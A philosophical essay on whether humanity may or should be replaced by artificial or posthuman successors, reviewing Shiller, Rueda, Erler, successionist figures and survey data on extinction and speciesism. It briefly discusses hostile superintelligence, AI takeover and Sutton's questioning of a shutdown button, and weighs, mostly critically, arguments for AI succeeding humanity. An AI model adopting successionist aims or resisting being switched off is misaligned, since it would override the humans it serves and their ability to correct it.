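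Great value often creates a duty to act under uncertainty, but the person acting can usually correct mistakes. A donor who learns that her charity is doing harm can stop giving, and a parent whose child is unhappy can try to help. With seeding, any mistakes have to be corrected before the launch. A person who accepts Sivula's four premises could reasonably conclude that her duty for now is to support research on the origin of life and the feelings of animals, and to help keep humanity alive long enough to use the results. If she learned that a comet would destroy all life on Earth next year, she might decide to launch at once. A welfarist who expected the new planet to be full of suffering would still object, since the comet would not improve the lives of the animals there.

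## Replacing humanity with artificial minds

People who design artificial minds may have much more control over what they create than people who seed a planet, who can't choose what will live there a billion years later. The designers could try to make beings that never starve and seldom suffer. That would remove the most serious objection to seeding. But artificial minds would need energy and materials that humans also use, and some philosophers and technologists think we should let them have all of these resources.

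### Shiller's argument

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that we should engineer our own extinction once we can design artificial creatures who live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy a beautiful theorem. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out the worst human traits. We grow old, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, and designers wouldn't have to copy these traits.

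Shiller also needs a moral principle, which he develops from one that most people accept, that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves. Suppose a country can burn its coal or conserve it. The choice affects which couples meet and when they have children, so after two centuries the two possible populations have no members in common. The people alive then will each have a welfare of 40 if the country burns the coal and 60 if it conserves it. Nobody with a welfare of 40 can say that conserving the coal would have been better for them, because they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Most people still think it would be wrong to burn the coal for a small profit.

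Shiller then asks why raising future welfare should matter less than not lowering it. The usual answer is that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. But neither coal policy makes any particular person worse off, so a rule against lowering welfare can only forbid choosing the lower level when a higher one is available, which is very close to requiring the higher one. Shiller adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the far future, so if those counted and the good effects didn't, we could hardly do anything.

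He concludes that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, whoever those generations turn out to be. If artificial children would live far better than human ones on the same resources, then by this principle we should choose artificial children.

A critic can accept the judgment about coal without taking this last step. The people at 40 may have grown up beside rivers their ancestors poisoned, and they can complain about that even though they are glad to be alive. But a happy human born in 2200 can't complain that she exists instead of a happier machine, and the machine can't complain because it doesn't exist. So anyone who explains wrongs by the complaints of actual people, as Finneron-Burns does, has a reason to protect future generations from harm but no reason to replace them with better-off ones. Shiller's argument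 is more persuasive to people who object to the coal policy simply because 40 is less than 60.

### What he doesn't claim

Shiller rules out forcing this change on people who don't want it, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Humanity could end through generational replacement, or dwindle away as each generation had fewer children than the last. He sees no reason why the last humans should be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company.

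He also leaves open whether we would be obliged to replace ourselves. We might do nothing wrong by carrying on as before, and the right to decide what kind of children to have may give people the final say. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". In a footnote, he considers a more radical proposal, to end the suffering in nature by replacing all the other animals too, and finds it about as plausible.

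Shiller recognises that some readers will treat the argument as a reason to reject his premises. He asks these readers to say which one they would give up.

### Three objections and his replies

Imperfection may make human lives better. It is hard to achieve anything worthwhile without some chance of failing, and a life in which every wish came true immediately might be happy but meaningless. Shiller agrees that good lives need obstacles, but replies that designers could give their creatures whatever obstacles would help them, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. People also don't create hardship for children just to make later success more meaningful, for example by teaching them to waste money so that they will value being solvent.

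This reply works for most obstacles but not all. Shiller says we could make artificial creatures with gambling problems if we wanted to. A creature that lost its savings and then learned that an engineer had given it the problem for its own good might reasonably be furious, whereas humans have nobody to blame for most of their weaknesses.

Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Medicine may eventually cure most diseases and slow ageing, and genetic changes might make people kinder. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to create artificial creatures than to repair bodies that weren't designed to be repaired. He adds that even perfect humans would need food and plenty of room. Humans have already turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland, whereas artificial creatures might need no organic matter.

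The final objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans, who mostly share the same body plan and similar interests. Shiller adds that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. If the species has some value of its own, Shiller suggests, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

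Under that last concession, a few villages could keep *Homo sapiens* going, but they couldn't support several thousand languages, an orchestra in every city or much of a film industry. Someone who loves humanity for its culture, as Wallace does, would still lose most of what she loves. But once Shiller allows a small human population, the question becomes how many humans there should be.

### Are lives interchangeable?

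Torres writes that utilitarians think people are fungible containers of value. Things are fungible if it makes no difference which of them you have, as with two ten-pound notes. If people are like this, it doesn't matter who has a good life as long as somebody does, and a being who can hold more welfare is a better container.

Almost everyone would find this objection decisive against killing people and replacing them. No parent would agree to exchange her son for a slightly happier boy. But Shiller is choosing between possible beings, not proposing to exchange anyone who exists, and we often make such choices without qualms. A woman who is taking a medicine that would harm a baby may wait three months before she conceives. She will then have a different, healthier child, and nobody would accuse her of treating children as interchangeable.

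The objection is stronger when applied to things that outlast a single life. The woman's family, language and town all continue if she waits, but they may all end if humanity stops having children. Frick and Scheffler would count that as a loss even if every new being were happy.

Replacing humanity might also be a loss to the people alive now, and Shiller's principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little. Distress at being replaced would harm the people who felt it, whether or not their attachment to humanity was justified. Shiller compares that attachment to biases in favour of our own sex or race and asks us to set it aside. The loss might be small if artificial offspring continued human projects, as Danaher hopes, but it could be large if they had no interest in those projects.

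The word "comparatively" protects current people less than it seems to. Suppose replacement lowers the welfare of each of 8 billion people by 20 units, a total loss of 160 billion. If every later generation has 10 billion members who are each 50 units better off than humans would have been, the gain is 500 billion in the first generation and 5 trillion after ten. Shiller says that our reasons for replacement grow stronger as the benefits accumulate, so with enough generations, any loss to us would count as comparatively low.

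*Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (Rueda, 2022) sets out a similar argument about genetically altered descendants, whom some people call posthumans, in order to criticise it. The argument extends Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which is that parents should choose the child with the best prospects among those they could have. The principle applies only to people who intend to have children, so it gives nobody a duty to become a parent. But humanity as a whole clearly does intend to have descendants, and if posthumans would live better than humans, the same reasoning seems to favour creating posthumans. Such a duty would be odd, because humanity would hold it collectively and would cease to exist by fulfilling it.

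In setting out the argument, Rueda says that future beings have a greater interest in being born posthuman than human. This can't be right if it means that a particular child would gain, because a posthuman born in place of a human child would be somebody else. The argument works only if more welfare makes the world better regardless of who has it, an assumption its critics reject.

Rueda also mentions that posthumans might be dissatisfied with their own level of welfare and seek extinction to make room for post-posthumans. Shiller faces the same problem. If his successors had a welfare of 90 and then found a way to build creatures with 95, under his principle they should step aside too, provided the gain was large enough. The series stops only if some kind of life is the best possible, or if a generation decides that its own life is good enough to keep going, which humans could also have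 decided.

### Replacing people or living beside them

Artificial minds could have wonderful lives without humans disappearing. Shiller's argument for replacement therefore depends on scarcity. He assumes that the land, energy and effort we use to support humans could produce more welfare if used for artificial creatures.

Artificial minds might have to compete with humans for room on a crowded planet, but they wouldn't need air, soil or a mild climate, so they could live in many places where humans can't. If they had a million sites, including Earth, leaving Earth to humans would take away only a millionth of their sites. A strict total utilitarian would still count that loss, but most people who care about both groups would think it worth accepting.

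Rueda points out that the transition matters as well as the result. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably coexist for a long time. They might cooperate, or one group might dominate or attack the other. Rueda notes that a supporter might be content with a mixed world, but replies that the principle calls for complete replacement, so a partial one would fail to satisfy it. This seems to be a reason to change the principle, since it's hard to see what humans would be doing wrong by remaining in a mixed world that is peaceful and full of good lives.

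The methods Shiller permits would also be more likely to lead to coexistence than to the extinction he argues for. He wouldn't force anyone to remain childless, and some people will always want human children. If only 1 per cent of the present population had enough children to replace itself, there would still be about 80 million humans, roughly as many as live in Germany.

Rueda's objection about justice between generations is easier for Shiller to answer. Rueda argues that people and laboratory animals would bear heavy burdens now for the sake of posthumans who may never exist, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. Money spent on the project would also not go towards relieving poverty or slowing climate change. But Shiller's thesis applies only once we know how to make the better creatures. Until then, it doesn't require anyone to give up having children, although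 somebody would still have to pay for the research.

### If the successors feel nothing

Shiller argues that artificial minds could be conscious. Artificial parts already reproduce some of what neurons do. If we could reproduce all of it and connect the parts in the right way, the result would behave as we do because of similar internal processes. We have much the same reason for thinking that other animals feel. Shiller admits that this argument is basic. He also calls it very reasonable to think that we could never know whether we had succeeded, but points out that this doubt does not answer the moral question.

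According to *It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient*, about 40 per cent of philosophers believe that future AI systems will be conscious. The paper also lists several who have argued that producing consciousness on conventional computer hardware is impossible or infeasible, including Shiller in a 2024 paper. He could still hope for a different kind of hardware, but his first assumption is clearly not safe.

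Replacement might still have the higher expected value. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future with feeling successors 5, and a future with unfeeling ones 0. Replacement then has the higher expected value if the chance that the successors feel is greater than one in five. Using 40 per cent as that chance would be a mistake, because this figure is the share of philosophers who hold a view about AI in general, not the probability that a particular machine feels. The calculation also leaves out the option of building the successors, keeping the humans, and studying the question for a few centuries, which would preserve humanity if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

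Kammerer (2024) argues in *Sentientism still under threat* that phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to have an experience, probably has no special moral importance. If so, machines that have goals and relationships but no feelings might still have lives that matter.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024) tests this idea with a thought experiment about your own life. Suppose a doctor could add many years to your life, but you would spend them like a sleepwalker, completely unaware of what you were doing. You might master chess and the piano, or finish a novel you would otherwise have left unfinished, though no conscious person would ever read it. Few people would want those years. The example is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on any view about computers.

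Erler was replying to Lavazza and Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), the paper on artificial descendants that Torres labelled "digital eugenics". The paper suggests humanoid robots that would learn to imitate our most important characteristics, rather than house uploaded human minds. Because people would disagree about which characteristics to keep, an algorithm might choose them. That would not remove the disagreement, since somebody would still have to decide what the algorithm learned from and what counted as success.

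Lavazza and Vilaça want robot successors only in case the worst happens, and Erler compares the robots to an insurance policy. Erler worries that the money might do more good if spent on preventing the disaster, and that the plan might fail if AI itself is the cause. A hostile superintelligence could stop the robots from ever starting work, or take their computers for its own use. A friendly AI strong enough to protect the robots from it could presumably have protected the humans too.

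The insurance could still be useful after a plague or climate collapse, but its value would depend mostly on whether the robots feel. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that even unfeeling successors could have instrumental value. They could act as witnesses to what humans did, and could try to create something with intrinsic value, either by making machines conscious or by repeating the natural processes that led to conscious life on Earth. On this view, Silent might one day turn into Other. Creating something with intrinsic value is a much more valuable function than witnessing, because a witness that experiences nothing does little more than store records.

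Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the gap between us and our successors might be small, citing research in which the AI model GPT-4 gave answers on tests of trust, fairness and personality that closely resembled those of people from many countries. This is poor evidence that the model had an inner life. It had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so we would expect its answers to sound human whether or not it felt anything.

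Erler thinks the proposal would be much stronger as an argument for developing conscious AI. In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça still say the successors would be worth creating, but they don't want anyone to hasten our extinction on the grounds that we are imperfect.

### Three standards for a successor

Shiller and his critics disagree partly because they judge a successor by different standards, and the same beings can easily meet one and fail the others. The standards are that the successor has high welfare, that it carries on values humans would endorse after careful reflection, and that it descends from humans in the right way.

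| Possible successor | High welfare | Values humans would endorse | Right descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that feel constant bliss and do nothing else | Yes, if pleasure is what makes a life good | Probably not | No |
| The composers in Other | Yes | Probably | No |
| Feeling machines that continue human science and art | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
| Distant human descendants who live well and torture animals for fun | Yes for them, no for the animals | No | Yes |

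Schwitzgebel notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that if humans matter more than other animals because they have richer pleasures and pains, then a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a human might deserve much more moral weight than we do. Anyone who accepts the welfare standard and thinks only pleasure makes a life good should want to fill the Earth with such machines.

Shiller wouldn't have to agree, because he describes good lives in terms of love, novels, loyalty and wisdom as well as joy. But humans admire these things, so the artificial successors he imagines would have high welfare by a human idea of welfare. His standard is therefore closer to the second one than it first appears.

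This creates a difficulty for designers. Rueda cites the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks that an experience can be valuable to members of one species and have no value for another. Jonathan Glover similarly warned against planning utopias for future people, because they probably won't share our values. The claim that posthuman lives would be better needs values that hold for both humans and posthumans. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, Vaccari (2019) argues that attempts to supply such values fail and leave the idea of posthumanity with no moral force. That goes too far, because we can understand why a life without arthritis would be better. But it is much harder to judge supposed benefits that no human could recognise.

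The second standard accepts that the judgment is a human one. In a 2022 essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger use something like it to forecast the value of several possible futures. They expect a future run by aliens to be much better, on the whole, than one run by an AI whose goals its makers failed to get right. They think aliens who evolved would probably have experiences and might well enjoy themselves in ways we could admire, while the AI might fill the universe with something that nobody would care about. These forecasts are guesses, since no one has encountered aliens.

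Soares and Bensinger can rate the alien future highly even though no human gains anything from it. Someone who uses their standard judges a future by human values without requiring it to benefit humans, so she can welcome the composers and reject an AI that humans built and used until they died. This is the earlier resemblance claim, except that the values are now the ones humans would hold after thinking carefully.

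Human approval, even after careful thought, might be only evidence that a future is good. One worry is that an AI that pursued the good might produce something alien to us. Forethought replies that, on many philosophical views, the objectively valuable things are what we would want if we were ideally reflective, and that human values will change dramatically over long periods anyway. Both points make it less worrying that a successor seems strange to us today, but they don't help us decide which strange successors we would come to approve of.

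Scott Alexander writes in *Should The Future Be Human?* that he would be more willing to accept AIs as humanity's successors if they were conscious, if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and if they had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. AIs would develop some of these traits whatever their goals. Even a machine that cared only about making paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines. But an extremely capable AI might never make art.

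In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery defends the standard of descent by contrasting human evolution with a hypothetical takeover. Chimps, or more strictly an ancestor we share with them, evolved into us. She imagines instead that chimps had kept llamas for meat, and that the llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over the planet. She thinks this is a different kind of process from evolving into a new species, and that replacement by AI would resemble the llamas' takeover. She would rather that our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if this happened more slowly and the future contained less total value.

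The story is hard to interpret because the llamas sterilise the chimps. Even if they do it gently, they take away something the chimps would presumably want to keep. If the chimps had died out from a disease, and the llamas had become clever a million years later, many people would be glad about the llamas. The ancestor we share with chimps also may not have benefited from having us as descendants. We have destroyed much of the forest where our nearest relatives live, and we keep some of them in zoos.

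Descent can still matter, as it does to grandparents who would rather leave the farm to their grandchildren than to a better farmer. But adoptive parents feel the same way about their children, so the descent that matters need not be biological. A machine that humans had brought up, taught and argued with might qualify. Panickssery thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction were almost inevitable, but she objects to the idea that we should choose one because it would be better than us. Lavazza and Vilaça agree with her on this, while Shiller disagrees.

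### Who defends succession now

Erler traces the idea of desirable AI successors to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and a 1994 article by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" People now call the view successionism. The name covers both those who would like AI to take over peacefully someday and those who would not much object if it killed us.

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page also accused Musk of speciesism for disagreeing that we should let digital minds take over. These are other people's reports of Page's views, so they are weaker evidence than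 his own writing would be.

The accusation of speciesism doesn't really fit the disagreement, because someone who refuses to hand over the planet to minds that don't exist yet isn't discounting anyone's interests. She might be a speciesist if such minds came to exist and she didn't care that they could suffer.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, compares AIs to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Hardly anybody thinks human DNA is sacred, but people still object to being killed. Even if AIs are like children, a parent would be entitled to stop a child who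 was about to kill the rest of the family.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has done the most to promote the phrase "worthy successor". He defines it as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself", according to a WIRED report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He told the reporter that his San Francisco symposium, which drew about 100 guests, was about a "posthuman transition". His podcast page presents the astronomer Martin Rees as believing that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, under the title "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". In an episode with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI, which seems able to include humans.

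In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told them that they could tie their moral aspirations forever "to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compares humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and thinks AI might carry the flame much further and experience kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine.

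If the flame in Faggella's torch image is consciousness, he has a strong reason to make sure that artificial minds are conscious before they replace humans. The image also doesn't explain why humans and artificial minds shouldn't both exist. Like Sutton's remark about DNA, Faggella's remark about chromosomes is aimed at a position that few philosophers hold. Grau and Finneron-Burns both reject a purely biological idea of humanity but still want humans to survive.

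Other guests went further than Faggella's definition requires. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in some sense. This is a very low standard for counting AIs as our descendants, since a machine could learn from every book ever written and feel nothing. A future with only such machines would be Silent.

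It is unclear how many people agree with them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that only a small number do, but that they hold very influential positions. Vox says the view isn't fringe and is becoming highly influential. A guest list can't show how many people agree, since people attend events out of curiosity, and Faggella invited at least one open opponent. Even a small number might matter, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, because so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs could affect everybody else.

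### What humanists reply

The opponent, former member of Congress Brad Carson, told the New York symposium that AI could simply be a tool that helps humans flourish. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI will inevitably replace humanity, but it is less satisfactory if the tools turn out to have feelings, because we would then have obligations to them too.

Vox's reporter asks to whom an artificial successor would be more valuable than humanity. She says that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is close to Korsgaard's view. It is as much an argument against ranking machines below us as above us, because a successor that could feel would be valuable to itself.

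In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, Bakewell objects to an attitude she thinks is shared by people who want humanity to disappear and people who want to make it godlike. She thinks both treat present humanity as something wrong or temporary to be left behind, and neglect dealing with ourselves as we are. Shiller's list of human faults reads a little like this. He could answer that a doctor who lists a patient's illnesses doesn't despise the patient, but the comparison is imperfect because Shiller argues for replacing humanity rather than treating its faults.

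Pope Leo urges people to "remain profoundly human" in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, as quoted by Vox. Vox's reporter thinks this is too little guidance, because humans have always changed. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms now change what we pay attention to. A humanist therefore has to say which changes she would welcome, and she will probably need something like the second or third standard to do so.

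Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, tries to explain the appeal of successionism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Believing that AI may destroy humanity is painful, especially for people helping to build it. An ideology that presents this outcome as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the discomfort, so Kulveit expects such ideologies to spread whether or not the arguments for them are good.

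This is plausible, and it gives people in the AI industry a reason to check their own motives, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. Borrowing money to open a business may lead a man to believe it will succeed, and he may still be right. Shiller makes the opposite accusation, that creatures attached to their own existence will resist his conclusion. That doesn't show that they are wrong to resist it, since evolution would have made us want humanity to continue whether or not it should.

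One commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that many versions of successionism are obviously bad but thinks it illegitimate to rule out every version now. That is hard to deny if one version has people freely having fewer children over thousands of years and leaving behind artificial minds that are their friends and can certainly feel. But nobody needs a theory of value to reject a plan to build something clever and hope it turns out well.

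## What surveys and experiments show about people's judgments

Cockell guessed that most people would prefer a living planet to a lifeless one, and Scheffler guessed that most people would feel profound dismay if no more children were born. Psychologists have now asked several thousand people related questions. Their surveys can show how many people share an intuition, whether it changes with the question's wording, and whether it depends on a being's species or its mental capacities. They can't show that the intuition is correct, which was Mannison's point about the last man.

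### Is extinction bad?

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 579 people in two American groups and one Chinese group. They asked whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In each group, between 66 and 70 per cent said it would be bad, fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

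These answers only roughly match Torres's three families, because someone with an equivalence view would also call extinction bad if she pictured billions of people dying in pain. Most participants did picture a catastrophe with great suffering. On average, they thought a painless extinction would be less bad, but still bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

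People's views about priorities depended heavily on how they were asked. In the first American group, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. The second group ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The groups were made up of different people, surveyed about twenty months apart, but the most likely explanation is that it is easy to agree that one issue matters most when you don't have to compare it with others.

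A strict total utilitarian who accepted Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives would make preventing extinction the top priority even if the risk were tiny. The median American in the first group thought the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30 per cent for it to be the top priority, and put the actual chance at 5 per cent. In a later experiment, Coleman and colleagues taught some participants to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value, and told them to use this method in their answers. This did not change how highly they ranked preventing extinction.

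Ranking an issue low doesn't show indifference to it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters, of whom 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, but voters who put rent and medical bills first may still care a great deal about extinction.

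### Killing, sterilisation and utopia

Parfit believed that the difference between a war that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, and he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction on 1,251 British participants in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. One group ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Of the 257 people in this group, 213 ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, and then said which difference was greater. Only 23 per cent of these 213 chose the difference between the two catastrophes, meaning that they found extinction "uniquely bad" in the paper's terms.

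Four other groups read altered versions. One group read about a catastrophe whose victims were zebras, and another read about one that made people sterile but killed nobody. A third group read the original version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The fourth read that, if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. Schubert and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

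| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors would reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The American result for sterilisation was too close to the original version to rule out chance. The other increases were clear in both countries.

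Someone with stable values could produce these shifts, so they do not show that people have no settled view. Suppose that Rosa counts the death of each 1 per cent of the population as 1 point of badness, and the loss of humanity's future as a further 30 points. If people die, the first difference is 80 points and the second is 20 + 30 = 50, so she says that the first is greater. If people instead become sterile, which she considers a fifth as bad for a person as death, the first difference falls to 16 points and the second to 4 + 30 = 34, so she says that the second is greater.

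Rosa thinks extinction involves some further loss in both cases, yet in the first she would count among the 77 per cent who don't find extinction uniquely bad. Parfit's question therefore underestimates how many people think there is some further loss, because it identifies only those who think that loss outweighs most of the deaths.

The utopia version is also harder to interpret than it seems. It describes a wonderful future for survivors, but also the destruction of all human knowledge and culture if humans go extinct, which the original version doesn't mention. Some participants may have cared about the happiness, which matters on the total view, and others about the culture, which matters to Wallace. The composers in Other would replace the happiness but not the culture.

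Schubert and colleagues chose zebras because their extinction would have little effect on humans. Even so, about nine in ten participants in both countries ranked no catastrophe best and the death of every zebra worst. This is some evidence against the view that ordinary people accept the benefit claim, though some participants may have liked knowing that zebras exist.

Schubert and colleagues found the most distinctive judgments among 71 people, recruited mainly through effective altruism networks, who called reducing existential risk their most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the original version, which did not mention utopia. Oxford students were much closer to the general public, at 37 per cent. The philosophers and activists who write most about humanity's future are therefore a poor guide to what other people think.

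### Adding a happy person

Sidgwick thought that a new happy life makes the world better, and Narveson disagreed. Schubert and colleagues put the question to 183 Americans in a separate survey. On a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better), the average answer was 4.45. On average, participants leaned slightly towards Sidgwick, and with that many of them, the difference from the midpoint of 4 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the answers varied a lot, and a similar average could come from mostly undecided people or from two firmly opposed camps.

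People who thought that adding a happy person improves the world were also more inclined to think extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect match). The belief that extinction is bad correlated more strongly, at 0.51, with how good people expected the future to be. Many people apparently oppose extinction without thinking that each additional happy life makes the world better. This is consistent with the views of Frick and Scheffler, neither of whom bases the case for continuing humanity on the number of happy people.

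### Humans, chimpanzees and monkeys

None of these questions includes other minds as an alternative to humans. Experiments on speciesism do, but their participants choose whom to rescue rather than whom to create.

*The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) introduces a questionnaire that measures how far a person gives beings different moral worth because of their species. It includes statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." People's scores stay fairly stable over time and also predict behaviour. In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, Caviola reports that high scorers were more willing to give time to help homeless people than to help establish basic rights for chimpanzees.

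That preference might only reflect a belief that humans think or feel more than chimpanzees do. To separate species from mental capacity, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, asked 250 Americans to imagine humans with mental impairments and chimpanzees with the same capacities. Both could suffer equally. One human and one chimpanzee had a fatal disease, and there was medicine for only one. When both had the higher of two levels of capacity, 78 per cent of participants favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher level and the human the lower, 66 per cent still favoured the human and 14 per cent favoured the chimpanzee.

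A second experiment, with 253 Americans, included hypothetical chimpanzees whose intelligence scientists had raised to the human level or beyond. The share who favoured the human fell from 85 per cent when the human was more capable to 70 per cent when the two were equal, and to 53 per cent when the chimpanzee was more capable. Capacities therefore affected people's judgments, but for about half the participants they didn't outweigh species.

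The design can't rule out every other explanation, since participants may assume that the human will live longer than the chimpanzee or that more relatives will grieve for her. But *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people also give humans more protection when the humans can no longer suffer, so unstated assumptions about welfare are less likely to explain the whole preference.

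In later experiments in *Humans first*, participants judged what members of other species should do. Many thought that every individual should put its own species first, the rule both captains in the medicine case were following. Some went further and seemed to treat humans as more valuable in an absolute sense, so that even a nonhuman captain should save the humans. Williams thought this idea made no sense.

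### What children choose

Children give humans much less priority over animals than adults do. In two studies with 622 participants, Wilks et al. (*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, 2020) asked children aged five to nine, and adults, whom they would save in emergencies. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most children chose to save ten pigs over one human.

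Perhaps the children cared less about intelligence than adults do. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested this with a story in which a magical snowfall had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel the same emotions and pain. Participants could save one of two sinking boats. The researchers scored each choice as −1 for the person, 1 for the monkey and 0 for "cannot decide".

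When the person and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. The Spanish averages were almost the same, at −0.60 and −0.18. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries leaned towards the monkey, while adults still leaned slightly towards the person. Children seem to give less weight to species itself, though they may also be more willing than adults to treat any two options alike.

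The Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys. When all six were equally clever, the adults averaged 0.16, a slight lean towards the monkeys. Someone exactly undecided between one human life and five equally good monkey lives would be giving each monkey's welfare a fifth of the weight of a human's. In the earlier comparison of populations, a weight of 1/5 gives Other a total of 1.2 trillion, more than twice Human's 500 billion. Human came first only if the weight was below 1/12.

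Choosing to save one human over 100 pigs implies a weight below 1/100, which would easily put Human first. But pigs can't write music or plan for the future, so that choice may combine a discount for species with a discount for capacity. The clever monkeys are a better model for the composers, and the discount for the monkeys seems much smaller. This is a rough estimate from 91 adults, many of whom probably held firm, opposing views. People may also feel differently about creating beings than about rescuing them.

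### Minds that nobody has built

No one seems to have directly asked people, in a published survey, whether it would be acceptable for better nonhuman minds to replace humanity. The closest large study is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for which Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They used "subjective experience" to mean having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain.

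Among the public, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, and 31 per cent disagreed. Among the researchers, 17 per cent agreed and 59 per cent disagreed. Both groups were divided on whether the welfare of such systems deserved protection for its own sake. They supported protecting it far less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses.

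However, neither group wanted proof that a system had experiences before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median member of the public said they would need to be 67 per cent confident, and the median researcher said 65 per cent.

Opposition to building conscious AI doesn't show how much people think such minds would be worth. Someone may oppose it because she expects the machines to suffer or because she fears them. Fifty-nine per cent of the public thought that systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them. But a person with either concern could still think that a galaxy of happy machines would be wonderful.

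Opposition also varies between surveys. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, found that 69 per cent of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023, while 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. A year later, only 31 per cent of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey agreed with a government ban. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The surveys used different wording, and Dreksler and colleagues allowed people to answer neutrally or say they didn't know.

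Experts have mostly answered questions about what will happen. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked them when digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion humans. Minds with that capacity could also be miserable, so even an accurate answer wouldn't show whether that future was worth having. Public arguments between AI optimists and pessimists don't show this either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from a popular podcast and found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes.

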